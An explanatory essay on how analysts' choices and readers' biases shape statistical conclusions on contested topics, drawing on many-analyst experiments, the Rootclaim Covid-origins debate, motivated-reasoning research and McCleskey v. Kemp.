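*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment on a more contested topic. Seventy-three teams used surveys from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They had to submit their plans before running their analyses. Every researcher who finished became a coauthor regardless of the result, so nobody had a career incentive to find a striking one.

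The teams produced estimates from 1,253 models. A little over half were not significantly different from zero. A quarter were significant and negative, meaning that immigration reduced support, and 17% were significant and positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that it could not be tested with the data.

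To explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 features that at least three teams shared, including choices of method and facts about the researchers. The choices of method explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Altogether, 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained, which they attributed to countless small decisions that researchers normally make without noticing.

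Critics thought this was too gloomy. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037 standard deviations of support for each one-unit rise in immigration. The usual benchmark for a "small" effect is more than five times as large. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a trivial effect can be significant, so teams could disagree about significance while agreeing that the effect was tiny. The sociologist Per Engzell, in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), added that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because the surveys asked about six different policies. He also noted that much of the variation was among results from the same team.

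In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) estimated that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variation. They argued that this still matters because the teams' overall conclusions were split, and headlines usually feature a study's overall conclusion.

No team's analysis of these data supported the claim that immigration destroys support for the welfare state. But sampling error around a single tiny effect could not have produced so many significant results in both directions. A campaigner on either side could have cited a respectable analysis that found a statistically significant effect in their favor.

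The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much to discount such an analysis. If immigration has no effect, significant negative results should appear 2.5% of the time, but they appeared about 25% of the time. Suppose a study would detect a real negative effect 80% of the time. At face value, a significant negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.025, or 32, which takes a reader from even odds to 97% confidence in a negative effect. With the higher rate of false alarms, the ratio is 3.2 and the reader reaches only 76%. This calculation assumes that the true effect is zero and that results on other topics depend on the analyst as much as they do here. The discount is large, and it applies even if no one adjusted their analysis to get a particular result.

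### Whether analysts' politics predict their results

Before the teams began, the organizers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the answers to compare 31 teams that favored immigration, nine that opposed it and 31 in between. Teams that favored immigration tended to estimate that it raised support for social programs, while teams that opposed it tended to estimate that it lowered support. The raw averages differed only slightly. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines and experience, the gap between these two groups equaled the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

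Five choices accounted for 54% to 68% of the gap, depending on the measure of a team's politics. The choices were whether to combine the survey questions into one score, whether to count immigrants already in a country or new arrivals, whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years, whether to include every country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the methods but not the results, rated the politically moderate teams highest.

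The original analysis had found that the researchers' attitudes made no difference, but it had adjusted for the teams' choices of method. If attitudes affect results by influencing those choices, the adjustment hides their effect. Comparing smokers and nonsmokers with equally healthy lungs would hide the harm of smoking in the same way.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that the result depended on a coding error. The adjustment gave each mix of disciplines its own baseline. If only one team had a particular mix, the baseline fit that team perfectly, so the team couldn't affect the estimated effect of politics. This excluded four teams, whose results went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl coded the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect of politics was no longer significant.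 *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, stresses their further objection that the link between politics and results is nearly absent without the adjustment for discipline, and that Borjas and Breznau never explained why discipline would hide it. A reader of the post doubted that the outcome measured ideology at all, because some libertarians favor immigration partly in the hope that it will weaken support for welfare, and they would welcome a negative estimate.

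In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied that there was any coding error and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) observed that their critics had rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, and they suspected the critics of bias as a result. That is a fair reason for some suspicion, although people who recheck studies may choose ones they already doubt.

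A finding about 71 teams is weak if it depends on leaving out four of them, whether or not the coding was an error. Borjas and Breznau had themselves called their evidence exploratory. The conclusion that politics made no difference would also be weak, because the experiment included only nine teams opposed to immigration and could easily have missed a real effect. Anyone who wants to discount a study because of its authors' politics will need other evidence.

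### A random sample of published studies

The organizers of these experiments may have picked unusually messy questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in Nature, avoids this problem by using a random sample of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018. For each study, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data behind one claim, producing 504 reanalyses in all.

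Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes matched less often. Only 34% of the new estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% within 0.20. The new estimates were also smaller on average, at 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.73 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favored large effects, or the reanalysts small ones.

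For experiments, 44% of the new estimates came within 0.05 of the original, compared with 28% for observational studies. This difference matters for contested topics such as the death penalty, which researchers can't randomly assign to states. Agreement was no better with large samples or with analysts who rated themselves as experts.

These results are more reassuring than those of the immigration experiment. Opposite findings were rare, and more than half of the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 80 of the 100 claims, though all of them agreed for only 34. A critic who hires one competent analyst to check a published finding therefore has about a one in four chance of being able to say honestly that the effect isn't clearly there.

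### Calculating the origin of Covid-19

Analysts can differ far more when they have to estimate the probabilities themselves. Rootclaim, a group that applies Bayes' rule to public controversies, concluded that the virus behind Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. Saar Wilf of Rootclaim offered to bet $100,000 on the group's conclusions. According to Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, Peter Miller, a commenter on Alexander's blog, took the bet. Miller argued for a natural origin in a series of video debates, and the judges sided with him in 2024.

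The debaters, the judges and some spectators published their own calculations, and the most extreme differed by a factor of more than a trillion. Modest disagreements can compound into a gap that large. If two people assess 20 pieces of evidence and one always gives a likelihood ratio four times as high as the other's, their final odds will differ by a factor of 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

In this case, a few inputs accounted for much of the difference. The first known cluster of cases was around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, which is where one would expect a natural outbreak to start. Wilf eventually gave this a ratio of 0.1, meaning that it favored a natural origin by ten to one. Earlier he had suggested figures between 0.004 and 0.04. Others put the ratio between 0.0001 and 0.0004. Wilf also thought the failure to find an infected animal vendor (a ratio of 6.6) or the animal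 that passed the virus to humans (a ratio of 4) favored a leak, while the others gave these facts no weight. His three ratios multiply to 2.64, which slightly favors a leak. On these three points alone, he and the others differed by a factor of 6,600 to 26,400.

After losing, Wilf blamed the way the judges had combined the two sides' numbers. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he wrote that Rootclaim had deliberately avoided extreme ratios, to be fair to the other side, while Miller had not. He said that when the judges could not tell who was right, they ended up with something like an average, which the extreme numbers dominated. A debater can indeed gain from this kind of averaging by exaggerating. If one side says 10 to 1 for a leak and the other says 10,000 to 1 against, multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives about 32 to 1 against. But this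 doesn't show that Wilf's own figures were right, and a ratio can be extreme because the evidence is strong.

Miller had not meant his most extreme odds seriously. After he convinced Alexander that they were "100% trolling", Alexander corrected the record in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. The trillionfold gap therefore exaggerates how far apart people's real beliefs were, but the disagreement about the market remains even without those odds.

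### Whether the spread discredits the numbers

The final odds from calculations like these are nearly worthless on their own. Intelligent people who had studied the same evidence for months could get nearly any answer, and a reader who sees only the product of 20 rough guesses cannot tell which guesses produced it.

The individual ratios are more useful. Without them, Wilf might have called an outbreak at the market somewhat surprising if the virus had leaked, while his opponents called it very surprising. Nobody would have known that their estimates differed by a factor of hundreds, or that this point mattered much more than most of the others. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman hope for a similar benefit in *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms*, which separates what earlier epidemics suggest about the origin from the evidence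 about this virus, partly to find out where experts agree. Finding the disagreement doesn't settle it, and Wilf and Miller still disagreed about the market.

The immigration experiment provides some evidence that relying on verbal conclusions instead of statistics would not have reduced the disagreement. Breznau and colleagues compared each team's verbal conclusion with its own results and found that the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in the conclusions. Teams with similar results described them differently, so someone who read only the conclusions would have faced disagreement about how to describe the results as well as about the analysis.

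Publishing the spread of results has a drawback, however. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that when apparently precise results contradict each other, opponents can use them to suggest that scientists know nothing, a tactic used for years to delay action on climate change. Two conflicting studies can seem equally well supported even if 95 out of 100 reasonable analyses would have agreed with the first.

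### Multiverse analysis

One way to find out is a multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. In the death penalty example, she would run all 1,152 analyses and show how many found fewer murders, how many found more, and how large the differences were. She could then check which choices mattered. If the apparent deterrent effect vanished whenever the sample began in 1995, readers could focus their debate on the start date. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that Silberzahn and colleagues recommend this method to researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams.

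A multiverse analysis makes tuning much harder, because an advocate can no longer show only his favorite result. But one researcher has to think of all the options, and she may miss choices that another team would have made. The analyses can also share a flaw. If none of them accounts for some hidden difference between the states, all 1,152 may be wrong.

The share of analyses that agree is not the probability that they are right. Suppose a researcher finds deterrence with one method but not with another, equally good one. If the first method also involves three minor yes-or-no choices that hardly affect the result, it will produce eight analyses and the second only one. She could then report that 89% of her analyses found deterrence, even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

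The dispute over whether analysts' politics affect their results shows how much depends on which analyses count as defensible. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect of politics in 88% of them, using a looser standard of significance (10% instead of 5%). Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant effect in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred analysis and two close variants of it. Both pairs studied the same 71 teams, but each ran the versions it thought reasonable, so a reader choosing between their results still has to decide how to code the disciplines of four teams.

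## Whether critiques of statistics are applied selectively

A critic can often show that a finding depends on the analyst. In the random sample of 100 published claims, all the independent analysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34. Suppose ten studies find that the death penalty deters murder and ten equally good ones find that it doesn't. A critic asks five analysts to recheck each of the ten studies he dislikes, and discards any study that one of them fails to confirm. At that rate he would keep three or four of them, and could report that ten studies support his side and only three or four support the other. Even if all his objections were honest, the count would be skewed because he never rechecked the ten studies he liked.

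Scott Alexander calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" when someone applies a standard of proof to an opponent's claim but not to comparable claims they accept.

### Heraclitus and the ox

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), reposted on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus reportedly taught that nobody can step into the same river twice. Perry imagines someone claiming Heraclitus's ox by arguing that it has changed since Heraclitus bought it, so it isn't the ox he paid for. Heraclitus would quickly have found a looser idea of sameness that was good enough to decide who owns an ox.

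Alexander imagines Heraclitus as a thief who steals cattle and tells the ranchers that nobody owns anything because nothing stays the same. Heraclitus then puts the money in a bank and expects the banker to treat him next week as the same man. He could apply his theory consistently and give up property, or he could admire it as philosophy and leave other people's cattle alone. Alexander's objection is that Heraclitus applies the theory only when it benefits him.

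His statistical example is an imaginary "Science Czar" who reviews research on the minimum wage. When economists find that the minimum wage helps the economy, with a p-value below 0.05, the Czar asks for 0.01. When they reach 0.01, he asks for a randomized trial. Every country in the world splits in half for a ten-year trial, the results favor the minimum wage, and he worries about unpublished trials. These are all real concerns. But when a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction, he declares the question settled.

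The czar's inconsistency is easy to show because the study he accepts addresses the same question and is worse in nearly every respect he had complained about. Usually, though, people disagree about which cases are comparable. Alexander accused the journalist Matthew Yglesias of an isolated demand for rigor for arguing that humanitarian air strikes do less good per dollar than preventing malaria, since Yglesias would presumably never abolish public television on those grounds. But people defend humanitarian air strikes as a way of saving foreigners' lives, which nobody claims for public television. Yglesias could reply that he was only judging the strikes by their stated purpose.

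Alexander also complains about people who will discuss the crime rate, which lumps arson together with theft, but won't discuss IQ without proof that it measures a single thing. A critic of IQ could answer that a crime rate is just a count, and that such proof is necessary only for someone who says one underlying ability explains the scores. But then he can't object to a bare comparison of test scores, and he should object if somebody explains crime by a general tendency to lawlessness without such proof. People who say that two cases differ can at least name the difference and check whether they accept its implications elsewhere.

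Proving a double standard doesn't refute the objection. If the czar says that a correlation can't establish a cause, he is right, whatever he thinks about Ohio. But his double standard does undermine his overall opinion of the minimum wage. It also means his listeners have probably heard about the faults on only one side.

### Experiments on unwelcome evidence

In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the classic experiment on whether people criticize statistics selectively. They gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. Some students read that the before-and-after study had found a deterrent effect and the comparison of neighboring states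 had not. The researchers switched the results for the other students.

Students thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing, and they found faults in the other. The quality of the methods can't explain this, because students rated the same method higher when its result supported their view. After reading both studies, supporters and opponents said they had become more sure of their original view. This second finding is less certain, because the researchers asked students how their opinions had changed, and later researchers who measured opinions directly have often found little or no divergence.

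People can also dismiss an unwelcome finding by deciding that science can't answer the question. Munro (2010) had people read summaries of research on whether homosexuality is linked to mental illness. According to The Psychologist, those who read summaries that threatened their beliefs were more likely to say that scientific methods could not settle the question than those who read supportive summaries or were in a control group. They also became more doubtful that science could settle unrelated questions, such as whether spanking works or whether herbal supplements affect health.

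But someone who says that statistics can't settle a contested topic may be responding to contradictory studies, which is a better reason than disliking the results. Psychologists in Germany gave about 900 people invented studies comparing acupuncture with massage for back pain, and asked them to rate from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that science could not answer the question. Among people who already believed in acupuncture, the average was 2.7 after eight favorable studies and 3.1 after eight unfavorable ones, much as Munro would have predicted, but 3.6 after four of each. People with no opinion about acupuncture, who had no belief to protect, reacted to mixed evidence in the same way, averaging 3.8 compared with 2.9 when all the studies agreed. So contradictory studies seem to produce more of this skepticism than unwelcome ones do, and contested topics have plenty of contradictory studies.

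### Whether skill with numbers makes people more biased

One might hope that people who are good with numbers would be fairer. In an experiment published in 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported nearly the reverse. They showed 1,111 Americans a table of invented results, such as this one for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

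People who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Of the 298 users, 223 improved, or 75%, compared with 107 of the 128 non-users, or 84%. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and had to say whether the ban was associated with more crime or less. The researchers swapped the column labels for some participants, which reversed the right answer.

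People who scored well on a numeracy test were better at interpreting data about a skin cream. With data about handguns, numeracy helped them when the right answer suited their politics but made little difference when it didn't, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Kahan and colleagues called this "motivated numeracy". On their account, people who can do the calculation do it mainly when they dislike the obvious answer, which would make them especially good at scrutinizing statistics selectively.

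Other researchers have had trouble replicating the effect. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) list four early successful replications, one of them by members of the original team. Their own experiment, on immigration policy, had 746 participants, fewer than half the number they had planned. They again found that politics affected accuracy, but did not find that more numerate people were more polarized. Some researchers describe *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as a failure to replicate the effect, while others call its results mixed.

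Members of the original team replied that replications might have failed because their samples were small and didn't represent Americans. Before running the study reported in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) asked one of the original researchers whether their proposed panel was representative enough, and the researcher confirmed that it was. They then tested 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study, on five topics.

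Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and adjusting for their prior beliefs about the topic reduced this gap only to about 8 points. But numeracy helped almost exactly as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and 2 points among the more numerate half. That difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues reported.

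Smaller studies don't establish the original claim either. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference in how Democrats and Republicans read data about masks, lockdowns and vaccines. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that numeracy made people more accurate overall but didn't affect how much their errors favored their own attitudes. In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) did find motivated numeracy when they sorted 1,000 people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. They registered their plan only after analyzing data from the first 429 people, so the registration offers less protection against choosing a convenient analysis.

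People judge numbers partly by whether they like the answer, but the evidence that skill with numbers makes this worse is now weak. A listener therefore shouldn't dismiss a statistically trained critic on the theory that training only makes people better at rationalizing.

Some of the bias may come from the difficulty of the task, since people who are put off by the division can fall back on what they already believed. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used invented data on whether Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer got a similar improvement in accuracy by drawing the proportions on number lines, and the improvement held whether or not the answer suited the reader. Anyone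 presenting statistics on a contested topic could adopt either remedy with almost no effort.

### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

Jonathan Koehler found that parapsychologists and skeptics of extrasensory perception each gave better marks to research that agreed with them. He argued in 1993 that scientists may be entitled to judge studies this way. If a scientist has good reason for her beliefs, a study that contradicts them is more likely to contain a mistake, just as a living-room thermometer that reads 50 degrees Celsius is more likely to be faulty than one that reads 20.

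To see how far this defense goes, suppose that half of all studies are flawed and give an answer at random, while the other half are always right. A reader is 90% sure of some claim. Imagine 1,000 claims that she holds with this confidence, 900 of them true and 100 false, with one study of each:

| Result | Sound studies | Flawed studies | Share flawed | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
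| Welcome | 450 | 250 | 36% | 675 of 700 (96%) |
| Unwelcome | 50 | 250 | 83% | 225 of 300 (75%) |

She is right to be much more suspicious of an unwelcome result, since it is flawed 83% of the time. If she has time to check only one study, she should check that one. But even before checking it, she must lower her belief from 90% to 75%. If she ignored the result because it is probably flawed, she would stay at 90%, which would be correct only if unwelcome results were always flawed.

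A welcome result multiplies her odds by 3 and an unwelcome one divides them by 3, so after one of each she should be back at 90%. On these assumptions, the students who read one study on each side and became more confident made a mistake. Lord, Ross and Lepper blamed them for using their judgments of the studies to strengthen the belief those judgments were based on, but not for judging the studies in light of that belief. Someone who dismisses every unwelcome study as flawed and counts every welcome one in full would go from odds of 9:1 to more than 500,000:1 after ten studies on each side.

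Checking also carries a risk for the reader. Suppose her check finds 80% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. If she finds a flaw in the unwelcome study, she can return to 90% confidence in the claim, because a flawed study is no evidence either way. If she finds none, her confidence must drop to 45%. Of the 300 unwelcome results, she would find flaws in 200. The other 100 would be 50 sound studies and 50 whose flaws she had missed, and the claim would be true in only 45 of those 100 cases. Her average confidence across all 300 is still 75%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

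So a study that a hostile critic has examined without finding a flaw should count for more than one that nobody has examined. In this example, the examined study counts 11 to 1 against her claim, while an unchecked welcome study counts only 3 to 1 for it. A critic who examines an unwelcome study closely, finds nothing wrong and still says he is unconvinced can no longer use Koehler's defense.

The defense also depends on where the reader's 90% confidence came from. If she got it from her political friends, her suspicion of studies that contradict them is still coherent, but she may be wrong. People on opposite sides of a contested topic can use the same reasoning to distrust each other's research.

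### McCleskey v. Kemp

Courts have to decide openly when statistics are good enough, so their opinions give an unusual chance to see whether judges apply one standard to all of them. In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of killing a white police officer during a robbery, and chose the death penalty. McCleskey challenged the sentence with a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, who had examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) sets out their raw figures:

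| Defendant and victim | Sentenced to death | Prosecutor sought death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 22% | 70% |
| White defendant, white victim | 8% | 32% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 3% | 19% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 1% | 15% |

Overall, 4% of Black defendants in Georgia received a death sentence, compared with 7% of white defendants. Most of the Black defendants were accused of killing Black people, and those killings rarely led to a death sentence, so the two percentages alone could wrongly suggest that Georgia was lenient toward Black defendants.

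After adjusting for 39 nonracial factors, Baldus estimated that having a white victim multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3. The justices wrote "4.3 times as likely", which isn't quite the same, because odds differ from probabilities. Suppose the probability of a death sentence would have been 20% with a Black victim, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.3 gives 4.3 to 4, a probability of 52%, which is 2.6 times as high.

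The federal trial judge had rejected the study. Some of his objections were reasonable. The records were incomplete, and the statistical significance of race dropped considerably when the researchers added 20 variables to a model with 230. But he was wrong to conclude from the model's R² of slightly under 0.48 that it "does not predict the outcome in half of the cases," because R² doesn't measure the share of cases a model predicts correctly. Fewer than one defendant in ten received a death sentence, so predicting "no death sentence" every time would have been right in more than 90% of cases.

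Despite these objections, the Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid, but it still upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, had to explain why the Court accepted weaker-looking statistics elsewhere. The Court had found discrimination in jury selection where Mexican-Americans' share of a county's population was twice their share of the people summoned, and it had accepted regression analyses like Baldus's in employment cases.

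Powell replied that a jury commission or an employer makes many decisions by fairly uniform criteria, so a pattern in those decisions is evidence about whoever made them. The Georgia figures came from hundreds of different juries, each of which could consider anything relevant about the defendant and the crime. An employer can also explain a disparity in court, but jurors can't testify about their motives, and Powell thought it improper to make prosecutors defend decisions from years before. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, he wanted "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that anyone had abused it.

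Powell also argued that McCleskey's claim had "no limiting principle". If these statistics could overturn a death sentence, similar statistics could overturn prison sentences, and defendants could complain of disparities by sex, the race of their lawyer or even the attractiveness of their victims.

Justice William Brennan answered in dissent that the Court had earlier judged claims of cruel and unusual punishment by whether a system created a substantial risk of arbitrary death sentences, and had not required a prisoner to prove that his own sentence was arbitrary. Among cases about as serious as McCleskey's, 34% of those with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14% of those with Black victims. So 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person in these cases would not have received that sentence if the victim had been Black. Brennan thought it intolerable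 to execute someone whose death sentence more likely than not depended on race.

Justice Brennan described Powell's worry about further claims as "a fear of too much justice", then argued that such claims would be limited. The Constitution singles out race but not looks. Georgia's criminal code of 1861 had one part for Black people, whether enslaved or free, and another for everyone else, which makes racial bias a more plausible explanation than bias about hair color. He also expected very few studies to be as thorough as Baldus's.

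Brennan's 20 in 34 is an average, and it depends on the study having adjusted for everything important. Baldus testified that he could not say what had influenced any particular sentence. This is a serious problem for the part of McCleskey's case that required proof that the people who sentenced him had intentionally discriminated. It is a much weaker objection to the part about risk, because an average over similar cases measures risk, and the majority had agreed to assume that the study was valid.

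Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented in McCleskey's case, had rejected a similar challenge as an appeals judge in 1968. The data in that challenge covered 55 cases, none of them from the place where the prisoner had been tried. McCleskey's data covered 2,484 cases, including those from his own county, and Blackmun accepted them. He changed his answer because the evidence had improved, as one would expect of someone applying a consistent standard.

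Blackmun also pointed out that the same district attorney had run the prosecutors' office in McCleskey's county for 18 years, with no guidelines on when to seek the death penalty. That makes the office look rather like an employer. But in a footnote, Powell gave the county's figures limited weight because they covered too few cases. He had already objected that the statewide figures reflected too many decision-makers. Both are fair points about statistics, but together they make it almost impossible for a defendant to produce acceptable figures.

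Powell accepted that statistics alone can sometimes prove discrimination, and he cited cases in which they had. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), officials had granted laundry permits to all but one of the white applicants and to none of more than 200 Chinese applicants. A pattern like that would presumably have satisfied him. But a system in which race matters only in borderline cases, as Baldus thought it did in Georgia, could never produce such a pattern.

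The hardest passage to defend is another footnote, in which Powell wrote that the Baldus study "confirms" a reasonable level of proportionality in Georgia's sentencing. He did not require exceptionally clear proof of that, though the same study is no better as evidence when it favors the state. A defender could point out that McCleskey, not Georgia, had the burden of proof, but that only justifies ruling against McCleskey if the evidence is unclear.

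Powell later named this as the case in which he most wished he had voted differently, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*. But he told his biographer, John Jeffries, that he would by then have voted against the death penalty in any case, so his regret does not show that Baldus's statistics had persuaded him.

### Testing a charge against one camp

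People often say that the other side's statistics are unusually bad. Alexander did so himself six months before he wrote about Heraclitus. After criticizing an article that claimed a man was more likely to be hit by a comet than falsely accused of rape, he said that feminist blogs were the only place where he consistently saw thousands of intelligent people repeat figures that were wrong by factors of several thousand. He advised readers to distrust everything from that source by default.

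Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, suspected that most groups making political claims use misleading statistics, because mistakes are hard to avoid and pointing out your own side's mistakes feels like treason. In *Are Feminist Blog Stats Atypically Bad?* (2014), he took the first ten posts containing statistics from a tag on the feminist site Jezebel and the first ten suitable posts from a men's rights forum on Reddit, and planned to check the accuracy of all twenty.

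The post examined only the first, a Jezebel article about female characters in games and films. One of its three claims was fine. Another compared women's share of all gamers, including people who play on their phones, with the heroes of the best-selling games in shops, which is a different market. The third was that the internet was breaking down barriers in film, because women had led three of the ten biggest films of 2013, two in 2012 and none in 2011. Kaufman looked at twenty years of films and found a slower improvement in the top ten, much of which disappeared when he counted the top 25. By his count, women led four of the top 25 in 2013 and seven in 2001. These are errors, but they are much smaller than a factor of several thousand.

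A single post from one side isn't enough to compare the two. Kaufman's design is still good, because he chose the posts by a rule before he knew what was in them and meant to examine both sides the same way. Alexander had relied on examples that annoyed him enough to write about, and a sample containing only errors can't show how common errors are.

Whether ten posts from each side would be enough depends on the charge. If half of one camp's posts contained an enormous error, a sample of ten would almost certainly include at least one. If only one post in twenty did, the sample would miss them all 60% of the time. Testing a milder charge takes a much larger sample. A checker would need about 80 posts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between serious errors in 40% of one side's posts and 20% of the other's. It would also help if someone else removed the names and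 slogans first, so that the checker didn't know whose numbers he was grading, although that might be impossible with posts about women in films.

### Three safeguards

People can guard against criticizing selectively by setting their standard before they see a result. In the dispute over motivated numeracy, Stagnaro and colleagues got agreement on the sample before they collected any data, so nobody could reasonably object afterward that it was the wrong kind. An ordinary reader can similarly read a study's methods and decide how much it should count before looking at its findings. This works badly for famous studies, whose results most readers already know. Nor can a reader anticipate every flaw. Someone who had approved Cyril Burt's methods in advance would still have been right to object when the same correlation appeared three times. But a reader who adds an objection after seeing the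 result should ask whether he would have thought of it if the result had gone the other way.

A second safeguard is to apply the same standard to a finding one likes. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a version of this in 1984 by repeating the death penalty experiment with extra instructions. Telling students to be fair and unbiased did little good, presumably because they already thought they were being fair. Telling them to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result largely removed the bias. Had Ronald Fisher asked himself a similar question, he might have noticed that his own evidence from twins was an association, like the smoking studies he dismissed for that reason.

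A reader who tries this needn't rate both studies equally. In the example with 1,000 claims, she was right to think the unwelcome study more likely to be flawed. But each study has to be able to shift her belief by the same amount. Narrow questions also help. The scientists in Koehler's study were more biased when judging a study's general quality than when judging specific matters, such as whether the researchers had randomized properly.

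The third safeguard, saying what data would suffice, is the easiest to use in an argument, because it takes only one question and the answer is hard to take back. It would have stopped the Science Czar at his second demand. But a critic can name data that nobody could supply. No legislature will assign the death penalty to states at random, so a skeptic who would accept only a randomized trial has in effect said that statistics can't show whether the death penalty deters murder. He may be right, but then he can't consistently cite murder rates when they agree with him. If he is confident that the death penalty does or doesn't deter murder, he needs to explain what that confidence is based on.
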